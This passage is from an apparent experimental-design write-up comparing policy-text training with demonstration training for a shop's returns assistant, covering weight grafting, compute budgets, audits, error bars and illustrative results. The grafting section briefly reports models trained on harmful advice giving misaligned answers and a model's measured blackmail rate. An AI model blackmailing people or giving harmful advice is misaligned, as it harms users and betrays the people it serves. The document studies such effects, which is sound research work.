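2. **General chat training:** 90 million tokens, identical in every arm, with all conversations about returns removed.
3. **Conversations:** 6,000 conversations of 500 tokens, for two passes.
4. **More general chat training:** another 10 million tokens, identical in every arm.

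Without the fourth stage, the demonstrations would be the last thing the model trained on before the test, while the rule text would be followed by 90 million tokens of other training. The fourth stage reduces the advantage the demonstrations get from being more recent, but doesn't remove it. The remaining difference in timing is part of what the experiment compares, because developers normally train on rule text first and demonstrations later.

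### Why grafting suits only the pilot

Chat training makes up nearly half of each run, so an experimenter may want to do it only once. Grafting makes this possible. It trains the base model on the documents, then adds the resulting change in the weights to a finished chat model:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + (\theta_{\text{documents}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Nutter and colleagues show that this does less damage than training the chat model on documents directly. In one experiment, a chat model got 82% of school mathematics problems right before training on documents about animal welfare and 3% afterwards. The grafted version got 65%.

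Grafting would distort this comparison, however, because it works poorly for conversations. When Nutter and colleagues trained a chat model directly on harmful medical or financial advice, it gave misaligned answers to 15% or 17% of unrelated questions. Grafting the same training from a base model produced almost no misaligned answers unless they multiplied the weight change by about 2.5 to 3. Demonstrations would therefore seem much less effective when grafted than when used to train the chat model directly.

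Grafting can also make documents look more effective than they are, because the grafted weight change skips the chat training that might weaken it. In a 120-billion-parameter model trained on constitution documents before its chat training, the blackmail rate was 31.5%, compared with 37% for a control. After grafting, the rate was 1.2%. The returns experiment can use grafting to check with little compute that the documents have some effect, but the main runs should go through all four stages.

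### The budget

Every trained arm processes 206 million tokens in the same number of steps. The table shows what still differs.

| Arm | Loss-bearing tokens about the policy | Return decisions shown | Tokens a model has to write | Checking by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 0 | 0 | 3 million | 10 hours |
| Repeated rule text | 50 million | 0 | 3 million | 10 hours |
| Paraphrased rule text | 50 million | Close to 0 after the audit | 53 million | 110 hours |
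| Demonstrations | 0.72 million | 6,000 | 3 million | 10 hours |
| Demonstrations with reasons | 0.72 million | 6,000 | 3 million | 10 hours |
| Rule text plus demonstrations | 50.72 million | 6,000 | 53 million | 110 hours |
| Policy in the prompt | 0 | 0 | None beyond the first arm | None beyond the first arm |

People check 300 conversations from each set and 3,000 policy documents, spending two minutes on each. The prompted arm needs no training of its own, but the policy adds about 300 tokens to every customer request for as long as the shop uses the assistant.

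The paraphrases cost far more to generate than the demonstrations. For the price of 50 million tokens of paraphrases, a developer could generate another 100,000 conversations. If the developer is choosing between the two, the experiment needs an eighth arm with 106,000 demonstrations.

### Equal tuning

Each arm needs its own settings and the same number of attempts to find them. Each arm tries all six combinations of two learning rates for the documents and three for the conversations, and the experimenter chooses the combination that gives the most correct decisions on 400 ordinary cases. The unrelated-text arm has nothing to learn about returns, so it instead takes its document settings from the paraphrase arm and its conversation settings from the demonstration arm.

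The best of six trial scores is partly luck, so the experimenter doesn't count the trial runs as results and trains the chosen setting again with five new seeds. All arms use the final checkpoint, because picking the best one afterwards can change the conclusion. When Mosbach and colleagues picked checkpoints by accuracy on familiar data, only the largest models generalized well to unfamiliar data. When they picked by accuracy on the unfamiliar data itself, smaller models appeared to generalize well too. For the same reason, the experimenter shouldn't use any of the harder test cases to choose settings.

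The five tuned arms need 30 trial runs, and the six trained arms need 30 main runs. At 206 million tokens each, the 60 runs use 12.4 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total for a 12-billion-parameter model is about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. This would take about 620 hours on one chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

### Auditing the rule text

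The paraphrases should contain no worked cases, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. Even the descriptive documents of Baines and colleagues contained small ones, so an audit has to look at the text itself:

1. Tell the writing model not to mention any particular customer, product, date or price, except the limits in the policy.
2. Have a second model flag every passage in which particular facts lead to a decision, including passages that leave the decision unstated.
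3. Plant 100 documents with known cases, half of them subtle, to find out how many the second model misses.
4. Replace the flagged documents with clean ones of the same length, then have people read a random sample.

Suppose the second model flags 1,800 of the 100,000 documents. People then read 300 of the unflagged documents and find three more worked cases, a rate of 1%. That suggests the model missed about 980 cases, or roughly 80 for each rule. The estimate is rough (the 95% interval runs from about 200 to 2,800), but 80 examples of a rule that was supposed to have none could easily affect the result.

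Finding no cases in 300 documents would not be enough, because the true rate could be as high as 1%. To show with 95% confidence that at most about 100 documents contain a case, people have to read 3,000 and find none, which accounts for the extra 100 hours in the budget. If the audit fails, the experimenter can still run the arm but has to report the number of cases for each rule.

### Four levels of novel case

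Each level has 400 test cases. The examples below come from the second repetition, in which no demonstration depends on rules 5 or 6.

| Level | Example | Correct outcome | Training material that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New wording | An email thread from which the model has to work out that a sealed kettle arrived 12 days ago | Refund | Rule text and demonstrations |
| 2. New combination of rules | A clearance lamp, given as a gift and delivered 30 days ago | Store credit | Rule text and demonstrations |
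| 3. Misleading neighbour | An opened blender that works but is too loud, when the most similar demonstration has a faulty blender and a refund | Store credit | Rule text and demonstrations |
| 4. Rule only described | A set of six glasses, delivered 8 days ago, with one missing | Decline | Rule text only, so the information is unequal |

At level 2, the demonstrations include gifts and clearance items but never a clearance item given as a gift. They determine the correct outcome for that combination only if the candidate rules are limited to a written list. If every gift in the training data had earned a full refund, "gifts always earn refunds" would fit the demonstrations as well as the real policy does. The demonstrations therefore need to include some gifts with broken seals, which earn store credit.

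For level 3, the experimenter writes many candidate cases and uses a text-similarity program to find the closest demonstration to each. The experimenter keeps only the cases whose outcome differs from that of their closest demonstration. A program that copied the answer of the closest demonstration would score 0% on level 3, though it might do well on level 1. A large drop from level 1 to level 3 suggests that a model relies on surface similarity.

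Level 4 cases come in pairs that differ in one fact and have different outcomes. The customer who returns five of the six glasses is paired with one who returns all six and gets a refund. A model that ignores the missing glass gives both customers the same answer, so it can't get more than 50% right. The demonstrations in this repetition never mention torn cartons or sets, so they can't teach the model to ignore these facts. Testing level 4 before and after the conversation stage would reveal any decline like the one with the invented version of Python.

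Level 4 measures what documents can teach about rules that nobody demonstrated. The demonstration-only arm's training data didn't include those rules, so a low score at this level shouldn't count against it. Any average that ranks the two methods should exclude level 4.

### Training runs are the sample

Each model answers 400 questions per level, but the sample size is only five models per arm. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) likewise treats a training run from one seed as the unit of replication, and treats later measurements or training that start from that run as repeats. Each of the five runs therefore has to include the document stage as well as the conversations.

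Treating each answer, rather than each run, as an independent observation makes the results look much too precise. Suppose accuracy is about 70% and the standard deviation between runs is 6 points. Five runs of 400 answers give 2,000 answers per arm. If these answers were independent, the standard error of the difference between two arms would be 1.4 points, and a 5-point difference would look like strong evidence. When each run counts as one observation, the standard error is 6 × √(2/5), or 3.8 points, and a 5-point difference could easily be chance.

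In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) measured this error in simulations. When variation between runs was large, 95% intervals that accounted only for the choice of test items contained the true difference about 53% of the time. Averaging more runs did not help, because it only made the intervals narrower.

With *n* runs per arm and a between-run standard deviation *s*, the smallest difference that the experiment can reliably detect is

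$$\Delta = k\, s \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, *k* is 3.19 when *n* is 5 and falls towards 2.80 as *n* grows. With *n* = 5 and a standard deviation of 6 points, the detectable difference is 3.19 × 6 × 0.632, or about 12 points. Power of 80% means that if the true difference is 12 points, four experiments in five will detect it.

| Runs per arm | Standard deviation of 4 points | 6 points | 9 points |
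|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 18 | 28 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 8 |

Moving from five runs to ten would take another 30 main runs, or about 310 chip-hours, which is half the compute used for the original training. It would reduce the smallest detectable difference from 12 points to 8. This is probably a better use of money than a larger test set, which would not reduce variation between runs.

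The 6 points are an assumption that a pilot can only roughly check. The three runs by Kirouane and Petrocheilos scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but the 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7. They had interpreted several smaller differences between training recipes before they changed the seed. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a similar case, in which one seed's error rate appeared to fall from 4.9% to 3.5% with more training data, but the average of three new seeds stayed at about 4%.

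### Error bars for the test questions

The choice of questions is a separate source of uncertainty. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A shop cares about future customers, so it needs the second measure, which requires wider error bars. The report recommends a mixed model, a regression that separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For this experiment, the regression also needs a term for the training run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly separates question-sampling noise from noise in a model's predictions, which includes the effect of training seeds.

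All arms should answer the same questions, since some cases are hard for every model and that shared difficulty cancels out in a comparison. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference between arms on each question. The paper also shows that related questions can make results look more precise than they are. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The paired cases at level 4 are related in the same way, so the analysis should treat each pair as one item.

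### Planned contrasts

Seven arms and four levels allow 84 pairwise comparisons, and about four of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if all the arms performed the same. The experimenter therefore chooses four comparisons to test before training. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks researchers to report which analyses they planned and the smallest effect they could detect. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends intervals on differences, with a correction for multiple comparisons.

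Holm's method is one such correction. With four contrasts, it requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first failure. At the strictest step, 80% power requires a true difference of about 16 points. For level 4, the analysis compares arms within each repetition because some pairs of rules are harder than others. This leaves only five differences to analyse, so the detectable difference is about 14 points before correction, if the runs vary independently.

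Here is one possible set of results, with each score averaged over five runs.

| Arm | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 38% | 34% | 30% | 50% |
| Repeated rule text | 41% | 36% | 33% | 52% |
| Paraphrased rule text | 70% | 66% | 62% | 66% |
| Demonstrations | 93% | 72% | 56% | 51% |
| Demonstrations with reasons | 94% | 75% | 63% | 52% |
| Rule text plus demonstrations | 94% | 80% | 74% | 68% |
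| Policy in the prompt | 95% | 90% | 88% | 92% |

The planned contrasts would then read as follows. The intervals are 95% intervals before correction.

| Contrast | Result favouring rule text | Result favouring demonstrations | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased rule text minus demonstrations, levels 2 and 3 | Clearly positive | Clearly negative | 0 points (−9 to 9) |
| Rule text plus demonstrations minus demonstrations, levels 2 and 3 | Clearly positive | An interval close to zero, so the documents are not worth their cost | 13 points (4 to 22) |
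| Demonstrations with reasons minus demonstrations, level 3 | An interval close to zero, so better replies can't replace documents | Clearly positive, so better replies may make documents unnecessary | 7 points (−2 to 16) |
| Rule text plus demonstrations minus demonstrations, level 4 | Clearly positive | An interval close to zero, so the shop has to demonstrate every rule | 17 points (6 to 28) |

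The second result comes from run averages of 56, 63, 72, 61 and 68 for demonstrations and 70, 84, 73, 80 and 78 for the combination. The means are 64 and 77, and the standard error of the difference is 3.7 points. The p-value for the difference is about 0.008, below the Holm threshold of 0.0125. Of the other three contrasts, only the level 4 contrast also passes Holm's method.

These results would favour training on both materials. A team that could use only one would do better with demonstrations for everyday requests, where they lead by 23 points, though that comparison wasn't among the planned four. The model trained on both still gets about a third of the level 4 cases wrong. The model given the rule in its prompt gets 8% wrong, so the cases are clear enough, and most of the remaining errors come from training on the rule instead of supplying it in the prompt.

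The difference of zero in the first contrast does not show that rule text and demonstrations are equally good. To support that claim, the experimenter has to choose a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and show that a 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within it. With five runs per arm, the interval extends about 7 points either side of the estimate, so it would almost never fit within that margin. The formula of Knopov and Shvai gives about 25 runs per arm for a margin of 5 points. Their earlier study tried to establish equivalence with two runs per method, which gave it about a 3% chance of success.

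On levels 2 and 3, the interaction is 77 − 64 − 64 + 32, or −19 points, even though the second contrast shows that adding rule text to demonstrations raised the score by 13 points. Each material alone raised the score by 32 points, and much of what they taught was probably the same. An experimenter who reported only the interaction might conclude that the two work badly together. The interaction is also harder to measure, and five runs per arm can reliably detect it only if it is at least about 16 points.

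With saved checkpoints, the experimenter can also compare the demonstration and paraphrase arms at equal everyday competence. This means taking the checkpoint at which the demonstration arm matches the paraphrase arm's 70% on level 1, giving it the same final chat training, and testing it on levels 2 and 3. A score of 45% on those levels, compared with the paraphrase arm's 64%, would favour rule text even though the finished models tie.
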